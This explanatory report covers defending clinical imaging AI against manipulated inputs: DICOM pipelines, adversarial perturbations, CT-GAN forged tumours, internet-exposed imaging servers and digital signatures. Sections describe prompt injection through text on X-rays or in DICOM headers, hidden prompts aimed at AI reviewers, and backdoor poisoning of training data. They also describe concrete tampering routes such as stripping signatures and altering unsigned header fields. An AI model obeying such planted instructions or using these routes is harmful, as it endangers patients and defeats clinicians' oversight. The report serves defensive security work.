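# Defending AI against manipulated inputs: signatures, sanitization and robust models in clinical and other high-stakes pipelines

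## How a scan reaches a clinical model, and how it can be manipulated

Many hospitals use machine-learning models to help read X-rays, CT scans and photographs of skin, and insurers use others to process the claims that follow. By December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 692 AI algorithms for clinical use, 531 of them in radiology, according to *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024). All of these systems depend on data that someone else supplies. A manipulated input is data that a person has altered, forged or mislabelled so that a model, or the human relying on it, reaches a wrong conclusion. Developers can defend against manipulation in the pipeline, with software that checks a file's origin or cleans the file before the model reads it, or in the model itself, by training it to withstand manipulated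 inputs.

Radiology is a good main example because its files follow one worldwide standard and several hospitals have published how a scan reaches an AI tool. A single chest CT passes through most of the points where something can go wrong.

### From the scanner to the report

A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and its software computes cross-sectional slices from the measurements. That software may contain a neural network. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes reconstruction engines inside the scanner whose output goes straight to the hospital's archive as an ordinary image series. So even the "original" image is computed, and the earliest thing a hospital can check is usually the file the scanner writes.

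That file follows DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard format and network protocol for medical images. The standard dates from 1993, and almost every radiology device uses it, according to DICOM's own overview. The pixel data, the grid of numbers that makes up the picture, typically accounts for more than 99% of a DICOM file. The header holds metadata such as the patient, scanner, date and slice position. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) counts more than 4,500 header fields in the standard, and manufacturers may add private ones.

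A technologist looks over the slices at a workstation near the scanner and marks the study complete. The files go to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores medical images and passes them to viewers and AI tools. Chatterjee and colleagues built the next steps for abdominal CT at the University of Pennsylvania, and a chest scan would travel in much the same way. The PACS selects studies by the billing code for the type of examination, filters the image series on header fields, and sends what remains to a cloud server. Another program then checks slice thickness and whether the patient received contrast dye, and decides which model to run, if any. In 60 days, 2,697 studies reached the server, and the program rejected 1,706 of them on technical grounds. The other 991 took 2.8 minutes on average from first image to finished result. This process matters to a defender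 because metadata largely determines what happens to a scan before the model receives any pixels, and no person looks at the data in between.

Some hospitals send scans to an outside company's model. They first de-identify the scans, which means removing information that could identify the patient. Abed, Hergan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, describe how University Hospital Salzburg does this. The hospital replaces the patient's identity on each chest CT with a pseudonym, and a commercial model in the cloud looks for blood clots in the lungs. The IT department restores the identity when the results come back. In *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Integrated into the Clinical Workflow* (2024), a gateway machine de-identifies and encrypts head scans before they go to a data center in Hamburg. In both cases, the file that reaches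 the model differs from the file the scanner wrote even though nobody has tampered with it, so any defense that compares the two files has to allow for these legitimate changes.

The model still cannot use the file as it stands. For a lung-nodule model, *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) describes software that sorts the slices by the position and orientation fields in the header. It then converts each stored pixel value into Hounsfield units (HU), the scale of X-ray density on which water is 0 and air is −1000:

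$$\text{HU} = \text{slope} \times \text{stored value} + \text{intercept}$$

The slope and intercept that convert stored values to HU also come from the header. The software resamples the volume to 1 mm cubes, cuts out a 64 × 64 × 64 block around the nodule, clips the values to between −1000 and 400 HU, and rescales them to between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, a soft-tissue pixel stored as 1064 converts to 40 HU and reaches the model as 0.74. If the intercept is lost, the same pixel becomes 1064 HU, even though the pixel data hasn't changed. It is then clipped to 400 and rescaled to 1.0, the same value as dense bone.

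*SliceWorld* (2026), a model that writes CT reports, relies on windowing, which shows only a limited range of densities. Its software makes lung, soft-tissue and bone versions of each slice, stores them as the red, green and blue channels of a color image, and resizes the image to 224 × 224 pixels. The lung window maps 1,500 Hounsfield units (HU) onto 256 levels, so differences smaller than about 6 HU mostly disappear. The scans arrive in NIfTI, a research format, with values already in HU, and the developers avoid applying the conversion twice. Researchers often convert scans from DICOM to formats like NIfTI before analysis, according to *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard* (2023). This drops most of the DICOM header, including any signature in it.

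The result returns over the network. At Pennsylvania, the radiologist gets numbers that go into the report template and colored overlays for checking the organs the model measured. In Salzburg, a suspected clot highlights the case on the worklist and triggers a pop-up. A manipulated input can do harm in Salzburg even if a competent radiologist reads every scan, because the model's output affects which patient comes first.

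### What manipulation looks like

An adversarial perturbation is a small, usually invisible change to an image, computed to make a model err. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, write it as x′ = x + δ, where x is the genuine image and δ the added pattern. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step to reduce its error, whereas the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts δ to increase the error. The resulting pattern has almost no chance of arising by accident. To compute it, the attacker needs to know something about the model's parameters or training data, and success isn't guaranteed with the data alone. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, show a photograph of a harmless mole that a classifier rated benign with more than 99% confidence. After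 the photograph was perturbed, the classifier rated the mole malignant with 100% confidence, though the picture looked the same to a human eye.

Forged content changes what the picture shows. *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018) added and removed signs of cancer in breast X-rays, using a neural network that translates one class of image into another. Levy and colleagues give the example of someone adding a lesion to a brain MRI to support a fraudulent insurance claim for a lost sense of taste. A better model is little help against such forgeries, because the lesion is in the picture and a model that reports it is correct.

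Someone can present a synthetic image as a real examination when no scan took place. For instance, a claimant might attach a generated chest CT to a disability claim. No archive holds an original to compare it with, and anyone who checks can treat that absence as a clue that the image is fake.

An attacker can falsify a scan's metadata without changing its pixels. For example, putting one patient's name on another patient's scan lets a real tumor support a false claim.

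Attackers can also manipulate a model with written instructions. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. In prompt injection, the input contains text that the model follows as an instruction instead of treating as data. For example, small print in the corner of a chest X-ray could instruct the model to report normal lungs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the attacks on generative AI, in a taxonomy that the OECD summarizes in its *AI Policy Navigator*. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in material the model will read later, so the user may never see it. Hidden text can also enter through the software around the model. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) tested malicious instructions that a third-party system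 adds to the user's question without the user seeing them, including one meant to make the model prescribe more ibuprofen.

### The same faults without an attacker

Wrong metadata is common in ordinary hospital work. The explanatory part of the standard, DICOM (2026), describes a frequent arrangement in which the PACS saves corrections in its database but leaves the stored file unchanged, so the file's header is out of date. If the hospital changes Jane Doe's record to Jane Smith, software that opens the file directly still reads Jane Doe. DICOM has an optional field for recording the old value, the time of the change and the system that made it.

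Other errors start at the scanner. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* (2025) traces wrong body-region entries to staff who select a preset protocol meant for another body part. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), the series description gave the direction of view for only 56.5% of 22,274 images, and in 2.9% of those, relying on it would have meant mistaking a side view for a frontal one.

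De-identification can also damage a scan's header. In one collection of more than 1,000 patients at The Cancer Imaging Archive, a public research library, faulty de-identification had given the slices of a single scan separate spatial reference codes, as if they came from unrelated scans. According to *Reengineering Workflow for Curation of DICOM Datasets* (2018), this caused no trouble at first because early users read the pixels and ignored the spatial part of the header.

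A check for tampering will flag many of these files along with the forged ones, and honest mistakes almost certainly outnumber forgeries in most hospitals. The false-alarm rate, the share of genuine inputs that a check wrongly flags, therefore matters clinically. In Salzburg the model left 13 of 59 scans unanalyzed in one period and 6 of 46 in a later one. The reasons included mismatched names and dates and poor image quality, and three of those scans showed a clot.

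### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Proposals to authenticate medical images predate the AI that now reads them. In *Authenticity techniques for PACS images and records*, Wong, Abundo and Huang (1995) asked how anyone could trust records that exist only in "the easily altered memory of a computer". They tried cryptography on images from several kinds of scanner and discussed digital time stamps.

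A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A hash alone offers little protection, because anyone can compute one, so an intruder who replaces an image can also replace its stored hash with a matching one. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The scanner computes the signature from the hash with a secret key, and nobody can produce a valid new one without that key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but they also need to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a file that identifies the owner. It contains the public key, the owner's name and a period of validity, and is signed by an authority that has checked the owner's identity.

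DICOM files have been able to carry digital signatures since 2001, but the standard leaves their use optional (DICOM, 2024), and Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that very few scanners could sign anything. A valid signature shows that the signed data has not changed since signing, but not that the right patient was scanned.

### The warning of 2019

Machine learning gave people a reason to alter images in ways no human would notice. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) successfully attacked classifiers in three clinical fields, both with and without inside knowledge of the model. A March 2019 article in *Science* by Finlayson and colleagues focuses more on the motives for such attacks than on the mathematics.

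At that point Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in real health care. They pointed instead to American medical billing, where people already shape the input to get the output they want. They put medical fraud at $250 billion and described upcoding, which is billing for a more expensive service than the one the provider performed. Some of this shaping is not fraud. For patients with obesity, the Endocrine Society advised doctors to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome rather than the syndrome itself, because insurers tend to reject the combination of metabolic syndrome and obesity.

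In the main scenario, an insurer runs a photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before paying for the mole's removal. Fraudsters first submit photographs of other patients' moles. When the insurer starts checking whose mole is in the photograph, they switch to altering the image in ways people can't see. A doctor could also tilt the camera to an angle at which the classifier makes a mistake. This is hard to call fraud because a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

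Money is only one motive for manipulating inputs. A physician who is certain a patient needs an opioid, and knows a risk model will block it, might choose codes or phrases that get the prescription approved. A company running a drug trial might add noise to the images taken after treatment, if the regulator lets an algorithm measure the outcome. Levy and colleagues later added ransom, sabotage and getting treated ahead of other patients to the list of motives.

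Finlayson and colleagues thought that keeping vulnerable algorithms out of use until they are resilient might do more harm than good. They mentioned training models on adversarial examples and processing data to blunt tampering, but the general-purpose defenses of the time reduced accuracy. For the short term, they suggested extending the rules that already govern US hospital laboratories and storing a hash of the data when they are captured, so that investigators could compare it with what the algorithm received.

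The stored hash would detect only some of the manipulations in the article's examples. It would expose noise that a company added to a trial image afterwards, but it would miss the tilted camera, and it would miss the substitution of another patient's mole unless the record also tied the image to a person. As the chest CT example shows, de-identification and resizing also change the file, so even an unmanipulated input no longer matches the original hash. The comparison has to happen before those steps or cover only the parts that should not have changed.

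### Three layers, and an attacker who knows about them

No single measure covers all of this, so defenders work in layers. The first is provenance, a checkable record of a file's origin and later edits. The second is sanitization, which removes or rewrites the parts of an input that the model should not see. These may include stray text, needless header fields or faint noise. The last is model robustness, the model's ability to handle what is left.

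A tilted photograph comes from a legitimate source and contains nothing to remove, so the model has to be robust to the tilt. A forged lesion can get past both sanitization and a robust model, so catching it depends on checking the image's provenance. If a hospital scans a letter containing a hidden instruction and signs the file, the signature will be valid, so sanitization has to catch the instruction.

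Each layer also has to survive adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. A filter that removes one noise pattern may do nothing against a pattern that the attacker computed with the filter in place. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defenses whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Levy and colleagues got past five defenses for medical images, and advised hospitals to secure their systems and sign their images instead. An attacker who knows exactly how a signature works still needs the secret key, or a way to reach the image before the scanner signs it.

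## Finding where an attacker could alter the input

Anyone protecting a clinical model should first list every place where its input can change. For each place, the list should record who can write there, how many scans they could alter, and whether it comes before or after the point where a scanner could sign the file. The order matters because if a file already contains a forgery or a wrong name when the scanner signs it, the signature will still be valid.

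### Before the scanner could sign

The first point where an attacker could alter the input is the appointment. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) mapped a typical hospital imaging network in *CT-GAN*, using technical literature, commercial systems and their own surveys of hospitals. An administrative assistant enters the patient's details, and the technician at the scanner checks the patient's identity against them. The assistant's PC usually has e-mail and access to the PACS network, so one successful phishing message could let an attacker change whose name goes on a scan.

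The scanner's workstation is usually a Windows PC. Technicians use it every day, and someone posing as a service engineer might also gain access. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed flaws in a line of Philips CT scanners that took little skill to exploit, including passwords built into the software. Mirsky and colleagues write that scanners rarely receive software updates. Malware on the workstation could change an image before anything signs it, so it helps to sign images as close to the detector as possible.

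Photographs are even more exposed. A patient who photographs a mole at home controls the lighting, the camera and the file, and the picture usually has no digital signature. According to Levy and colleagues, placing adversarial noise in the physical world is much harder than adding it to a digital file. A patient who uploads a saved file can avoid that difficulty by editing the file first.

### Between the scanner and the model

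Once the file has left the scanner, an intruder's reach depends on where they are. Levy and colleagues note that someone on the PACS network can reach new scans, while someone in the archive can reach every scan. An intruder at a radiologist's workstation can reach only the scans that radiologist reads.

Many people and machines have a legitimate connection to the archive. Oncology, surgery and other departments load images from it, and staff Wi-Fi often runs on the same internal network. Someone with the right password can gain full control of the archive through the radiology information system, which tracks orders and reports. Insiders are also a concern. Mirsky and colleagues cite a Verizon report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on health care to them.

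Malware in the viewing software could alter what the radiologist sees while the stored file stays intact. The machines that de-identify scans or convert them for a model are a harder case because they are meant to rewrite files. Rewriting a file normally invalidates the scanner's signature, so an attacker who controls such a machine can hide a malicious change among the legitimate ones.

### Data from outside the hospital

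Patients and outside doctors still bring scans on disc, and some hospitals accept uploads. Whoever holds the disc can swap it or change its contents, and a patient with an insurance claim may have a reason to alter the file. The receiving hospital can check the scan's signature only if the hospital that made the scan signed it.

Research datasets affect a model earlier, during training. In *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (2023), Kelly, Quinn and colleagues warn that an intruder could change the labels that record what each image shows. The errors might not be noticed until someone tests the model. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo described a subtler version, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*. The attacker adds training samples that leave the model working normally until an input contains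 a particular scanner tag or noise pattern, which makes it miss a tumor or report one that isn't there. Developers have to retrain such a model because they can't patch it. A signature on the dataset would show who released it, but the labels could still be wrong.

The newest entry point is any document that an AI agent opens. An agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks through other software without a person approving each step. A hospital agent might read referral letters, web pages or journal articles, and anyone who writes one of these can try to give it instructions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Brendan Kelly, first author on the 2023 review, proposed at the same congress that when an agent takes in a document, its permissions should drop to those of the document's author. The article also warns that a DICOM header can carry instructions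 that the model reads but the radiologist never sees.

### How Mirsky and colleagues tested access

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tried to access the scans in its radiology department. They went in at night, after the cleaning staff had opened the doors, and connected a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network. This took 30 seconds. They could then reach the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 meters away.

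They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The workstation sent the scan twice, once to an internal web viewer without encryption and once to the archive using TLS, the usual protocol for encrypting network traffic. The images in the TLS transmission were also readable. Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

This was only one hospital, but it was probably not unusual. Its PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some of the systems did not support encryption.

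### How often the forgeries worked

The forgeries came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other classifies images as real or generated. CT-GAN replaces a small cube of the scan with generated tissue that matches the surrounding anatomy. One version adds lung nodules large enough to suggest cancer, and another removes them. The rest of the scan is genuine, so a check for wholly synthetic images could easily miss the change.

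The team tested the forgeries on public research scans. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 complete lung scans without knowing that someone had tampered with any of them. The screening software was the model that won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017. The results below are counted by patient.

| Scans in the blind trial | Wrong readings by the three radiologists | Wrong results from the screening model |
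|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| 10 genuine, healthy | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

These counts come from the paper's results table, which gives a 90% success rate for removals against the radiologists. The paper's text gives higher rates, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. It also describes the model as fooled every time, although the model still found cancer in four of the scans from which the team had removed it. These differences hardly matter for a defender. The same radiologists made one mistake on the genuine scans, so poor reading can't explain the result. They judged that about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

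The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still mistook added cancers for real ones 60% or 70% of the time and missed removals 87% or 90% of the time, as different passages of the paper give different figures. These percentages are rough because only ten scans were altered. The radiologists also marked genuine findings as fake and had little confidence in their answers. Warning staff therefore helps a little against added cancers but also leads to false alarms.

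The researchers also tried a simpler forgery, automatically pasting in nodules cut from other patients' scans. One of the radiologists spotted all ten fakes, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong noise texture. Since CT-GAN dates from 2019, a capable forger could probably match or exceed its success rates now.

### Imaging servers open to the internet

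An attacker may be able to reach a DICOM service over the internet, without entering a building. In the newest count, *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in January 2026 and found 6,646 addresses that appeared to offer a DICOM service. They discarded 2,625 as false positives, including honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. That left 4,021, of which 42 refused the connection. The other 3,979 accepted it from a stranger with no password or encryption, and 1,551 of them ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

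For ethical reasons, the team went no further than a harmless connection test, so nobody knows how many of these servers would have let a stranger store an image. The team also installed six products from five vendors in a laboratory. In the basic installations, any program that completed the opening handshake could use all DICOM operations, including storing files. Many of the live servers would probably allow the same.

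Yaben and colleagues could link only five of the 3,979 addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, so the total cannot be read as a count of hospital archives. Oleg Pianykh, who worked on an early worldwide survey, said in AuntMinnie's *Image security remains 'significant global problem'* that an exposed server might be a clinical workstation or a small machine in an imaging center. The count also misses some exposed systems, because it covers only five common network ports and leaves out web portals.

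Older counts used different methods, which makes any trend hard to read:

- The early survey by Stites and Pianykh found 2,774 servers, according to Yaben and colleagues.
- In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 with a quick search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.
- Yazdanmehr (2023), in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*, counted 3,806, more than 73% of them in the cloud or on DSL lines.
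- Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, counted 3,627 in November and December 2025, a third of them in the United States. Only five used the port meant for encrypted DICOM traffic.

Some of the servers in the last count may be fake. The count includes 526 running the image viewer OsiriX, and Yaben and colleagues learned of 147 honeypots that imitate that program. National figures also vary with the method. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 exposed systems in the United Kingdom on a single port, while Huq and Alves counted 75 across several. Still, three counts between 2023 and 2026 all fall between 3,600 and 4,000, which shows no clear improvement.

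Warning owners and vendors has had little effect. About half of the services that Yaben and colleagues found in January were unreachable by April, but they think this was mostly because temporary installations had gone offline or addresses had changed. They then reported the problem, scanned again in May and found only a modest improvement. Most of the vendors that replied were skeptical or blamed their customers.

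### What has happened outside research

An attacker could alter scans on an open server, but evidence that anyone has done so is much harder to find. Yaben and colleagues ran two honeypots for 324 days, containing data for 50 fake patients. They recorded 15 requests for the entire patient list, 12 of them from one academic institution that describes its scans as non-malicious. Nobody went on to download an image, and the study doesn't report anyone altering data. However, the honeypot software imitates only part of DICOM and is easy to recognize, so careful attackers may have left early.

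In their 2023 review, Kelly and colleagues discussed the scan alteration CT-GAN had demonstrated and wrote that "there has been no such attack to date". The fraud cases reported since then involve forged paperwork.

In the clearest case involving AI, a man in Shanghai used AI software to forge medical documents and claim that restaurant food had made him ill, according to OECD's *Man Uses AI to Forge Medical Documents for Restaurant Extortion in Shanghai* (2026). He took 2,500 yuan from two businesses before police caught him. Huanqiu's *上海一男子假装“吃坏肚子”并用AI伪造证明,向多家餐厅恶意索赔* (2026) reports that he started with pictures of another person's medical records and had the software change the name, date and amounts. Police noticed a blurred stamp, inconsistent printing and a suspiciously detailed cause of illness. The hospital then confirmed that he had never been a patient there.

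Insiders can falsify records without AI. Huanqiu also reports on a hospital in Shandong province whose legal representative, working with a nurse and an eye doctor, altered patient records to invent second hospital stays and claimed 310,900 yuan from public health insurance. Investigators found the fraud by analyzing records, comparing data and visiting patients. A signature would have done little to stop people whose jobs allowed them to write in the records.

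The largest recent case is a British fraud involving up to 2,600 fake medical reports, described in Insurance Post's *Zurich and HF expose fraud involving 2,600 fake medical reports* (December 2026). It came to light after someone questioned the medical evidence in a claim. The article's summary does not mention AI or scans.

Hidden instructions have also been used outside experiments, though in publishing rather than patient care. At the radiology congress, Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli cited at least 17 research papers that contained concealed prompts for AI reviewers. One contained an instruction to give a positive review, written in white letters on a white background, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

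Warnings about altered scans are far more common than actual cases. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) lists fraudulent lawsuits among the dangers, but the entry concerns a study in which radiologists and AI models could not reliably identify synthetic X-rays. Fox (2026), in *AI deepfake detection tool targets surge in synthetic medical claims fraud*, reports that US health plans are already deploying a product that checks diagnostic images for manipulation, but this information comes from the company selling it. Cuocolo warns of a possible future attack in which someone corrupts a few scans and demands a ransom for the list of affected scans.

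Insurers seem to take the possibility seriously. In 2026, China's National Healthcare Security Administration co-hosted a contest in which AI systems had to judge, among other things, whether medical images were authentic. The organizers' invitation, 全国医保影像AI识图大赛组委会's *参赛邀请函* (2026), gives no figures for fraud.

The lack of known cases is less reassuring than it sounds. Police could expose the Shanghai forgery by asking the hospital whether the visit took place. But if someone altered a scan inside the hospital's own archive, the hospital would confirm that the scan was real, and without a signature or an independent copy it might record the outcome as a misdiagnosis. The present record doesn't show whether altered scans are very rare or hospitals are missing them.

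### What an attacker needs at each point

To perturb pixels, an attacker needs some knowledge of the model as well as access to the file. Levy and colleagues point out that an attacker might buy the AI product and extract the model from it. Forging a lesion requires no knowledge of the hospital's model, and Mirsky and colleagues trained their forgery tool on free public scans.

Anyone who can write to the archive can therefore forge a lesion as well as perturb pixels, and forgery may serve them better. A radiologist who looks at a perturbed scan still sees the true anatomy and can overrule the model, but a forged lesion can deceive both the radiologist and the model. Training the model to resist perturbations would not stop forgery, which is easier to carry out and harder for the hospital to catch.

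The table assumes the scanner's workstation signs each finished file. "If model known" means the attacker needs knowledge of the model as well as access.

| Entry point | Before or after signing | Access the attacker needs | Forged or swapped image | Perturbed pixels | False metadata or labels | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment record | Before | Staff login or the assistant's PC | No | No | Yes | Yes, in text fields |
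| Scanner workstation | Before | Physical access, an insider or malware | Yes | If model known | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital network | After | A device on the network and readable traffic | Yes | If model known | Yes | Yes |
| Archive | After | Write access through a password, an insider or an open server | Yes | If model known | Yes | Yes |
| Viewer, de-identification or conversion software | After | Control of that machine | Yes | If model known | Yes | Yes |
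| Outside scan on disc or by upload | After, if the first hospital signed | The disc or an upload account | Yes | If model known | Yes | Yes |
| Patient photo | Usually unsigned | A camera and editing software | Yes | If model known | Yes | Yes |
| Research dataset | Usually unsigned | Ability to contribute to or edit the data | Yes | If training method known | Yes | Yes, if the model reads text |
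| Document read by an agent | No scanner signature | Ability to send or publish the document | Yes, if it contains images | If model known | Yes | Yes |

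## Signing medical images at the scanner and verifying them before analysis

After a scanner writes a file, the scan passes through the network, the archive and conversion software before it reaches the AI tool. If the scanner signs the file and the tool checks the signature just before analysis, the tool can detect a change made to the signed data at any of these points, but hospitals rarely sign and check scans this way.

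### How the scanner signs a file

A DICOM file consists of data elements, each with a numeric tag, a data type, a length and a value. The patient's name is one element, and the grid of pixels is another. The scanner's software first selects which elements to sign and lists their tags in the file. DICOM's *Update digital signatures and hash algorithms* (2025), a proposal to revise the signing rules, excludes from signing elements of unknown type, existing signatures, and fields that record the length of a group of elements. Those lengths can change when somebody edits an unsigned field.

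The software then joins the chosen elements into one string of bytes, in the order they appear in the file. It adds some details of the signature itself, such as its date and purpose, and computes a hash of the whole string. A CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels contains about half a megabyte of pixel data, but a hash computed with SHA-256, a common hash function, is only 256 bits long.

Next, the scanner signs the hash with its secret key. The current DICOM rules use RSA, a method based on arithmetic with very large numbers. Without the padding that real systems add, signing and checking look like this:

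$$s = h^d \bmod n \qquad \text{and} \qquad s^e \bmod n = h$$

Here *h* is the hash, *s* is the signature, *d* is the secret key, and *e* and *n* together form the public key. "Mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Suppose *n* is 33, *d* is 7 and *e* is 3. A hash of 4 then gives the signature 16, because 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. Anyone with the public key can recover the hash from the signature, because 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. With numbers this small, an attacker could easily work out *d*. Draft rules for new DICOM signatures require an *n* of at least 3,072 bits, or about 925 decimal digits. No publicly known method can recover *d* on today's computers when *n* is that large.

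Finally, the software writes the signature and the scanner's certificate into the header. One file can carry several signatures, each covering its own list of elements.

### How the AI tool checks the signature

The AI tool, or a program that runs just before it, reads the list of signed elements, rebuilds the string of bytes and recomputes its hash. It then applies the public key to the stored signature. If the result matches the new hash, none of the listed elements has changed since signing.

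Checking the signature with the public key isn't enough, because that key comes from a certificate in the same file. An attacker could alter the scan, sign it with a new key and attach a homemade certificate. The tool therefore needs a list of the certificates, or the issuing authorities, that the hospital trusts. It also has to check that the certificate was in force and that the authority hasn't revoked it, for example because the key was stolen. And it should check which elements the signature covers, since a valid signature might cover only the date of the scan.

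All of this has to happen before any software converts the scan for the model, and before de-identification, which normally breaks the signature. Ideally, the same machine checks the scan, converts it and runs the model, so that nobody can alter the file between those steps.

### Who signs, and what they sign

A signature profile is a set of rules that specifies whom a signature represents, its purpose and which elements it must cover. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) defines profiles for three purposes. The report profile applies to structured reports, DICOM files that store findings as organized entries.

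| Profile | Who or what signs | What the signature must cover | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The scanner or other device that made the file | Pixels, identifiers of the image and study, equipment details | The pixels have not changed since the device made the file |
| Authorization | A technician or physician, identified by a login or smart card | Pixels, identifiers, and any values the person could check, such as those on the screen | The pixels are the ones this person saw when approving the image |
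| Structured report | The people responsible for the report | The findings, the time of observation and the lists of images used as evidence | The findings have not changed since signing |

When a physician has verified a report, the signature must also cover the physician's identity and the time of verification, according to DICOM.

A creator signature is automatic, so it doesn't show that anyone looked at the images. An authorization signature does, but an AI tool often receives the scan within minutes, before a radiologist has opened it. Only the technologist could have approved the images by then, so a hospital that wants a person's approval on record before the model runs could have the technologist sign when marking the study complete.

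### A worked example

Suppose a scanner signs every slice of a chest CT under the creator profile, covering only what the profile requires, and an intruder later gains write access to the archive.

The intruder first raises one stored pixel value by 1. With a slope of 1, this changes the density by 1 HU, which no radiologist could see. In the toy numbers above, the AI tool hashes the altered slice and gets 9 instead of 4. The stored signature still gives 4, so the check fails. A forged tumor would fail the check in the same way.

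The intruder then restores the pixel and changes the patient's name. DICOM's *CT Image IOD Module Table* puts the patient's details and the pixels in separate modules, which are groups of related elements. The minimum list in the 2024 edition of DICOM's creator profile doesn't include the module with the patient's details. The hash therefore stays the same, the signature remains valid, and the tool accepts the scan under the wrong name.

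Other unsigned fields could mislead the model directly. The minimum list omits the modules that hold the slice position, slope and intercept in an ordinary CT file. A wrong intercept can make soft tissue look like dense bone to a model, so an intruder might change the result without touching a signed element. The profile allows a scanner to sign more than the minimum, and a hospital should ask its supplier to sign every element that the model's software reads.

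Hospitals often have to correct patients' names, and each correction would break a signature that covered the name. This may be why the minimum list leaves the name out.

Lastly, the intruder adds a forged tumor and deletes the signature, which takes no secret key. Signing software ordinarily includes a way to remove signatures, as OFFIS's open-source tool *dcmsign* (2022) does. The altered scan is still a valid DICOM file because the standard makes signatures optional. The AI tool then has no signature to check, and if it accepts unsigned scans from older machines, it will accept the forgery too.

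The AI tool can't treat every missing signature as a sign of tampering. Under DICOM's basic rules for handling signatures, an archive must, before sending a file on, remove any signature that its own reformatting may have broken. It then adds a new signature for the elements it could verify on arrival. The tool then relies on the archive's key instead of the scanner's, so an intruder who controls the archive may be able to get a forgery signed.

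A hospital can close much of this gap by listing the scanners that sign their scans and refusing to run the model on unsigned scans from them. The file's header can't reliably identify the scanner, because an intruder who removes the signature can also change the header to name one of the older machines that don't sign. The tool would have to check the scan against a separate record, such as the examination schedule.

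Each CT slice is usually a separate file with its own signature. An intruder could delete the slices that show a tumor without invalidating the signatures on the rest. In DICOM, a document that refers to a set of images can store the signature or hash of each one. If the hospital signed such a document at the end of every examination and kept a copy outside the archive, the AI tool could detect missing slices as well as missing signatures.

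### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid creator signature doesn't prove that an image is genuine, because malware on the scanner could get forgeries signed. Service or installation engineers typically install the secret key, so an impostor with the same access might also copy it and sign forgeries until the hospital revokes the certificate. Keeping the key in a chip that never releases it would prevent copying, but malware could still send forged images to the chip for signing.

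If a technologist scans Jane Doe under another patient's appointment, even an authorization signature will cover the wrong name along with the pixels. A physician can also sign a mistaken diagnosis, and a model can misread a genuine scan.

### Why hospitals rarely use signatures

In 2020 Eichelberg and colleagues blamed a "chicken and egg" problem. Hospitals had little reason to demand signing from one supplier while most of their other devices couldn't do it, and suppliers had little reason to build a feature that few customers requested. There seems to be no recent public count of the scanners that can sign, so support may have improved since then. A buyer can check an individual product in its supplier's conformance statement, which lists the parts of DICOM that the product supports. The template for these statements in DICOM's *Conformance* (2026) has a section for signature profiles,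 which suppliers mark "N/A" if the product supports none.

Managing the keys is also hard. Every device that signs images needs a secret key and a certificate, and every device that verifies them needs rules about which certificates to trust. Certificates expire, and the hospital must renew them across equipment from many manufacturers. Eichelberg and colleagues found no widely accepted standard for doing this automatically in a PACS. Zhang, Ge and colleagues write in *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft revision of the DICOM standard, that DICOM signatures still use a certificate format from 1993 that most issuing authorities and software no longer support. A hospital following the current rules exactly might therefore struggle to obtain a suitable certificate.

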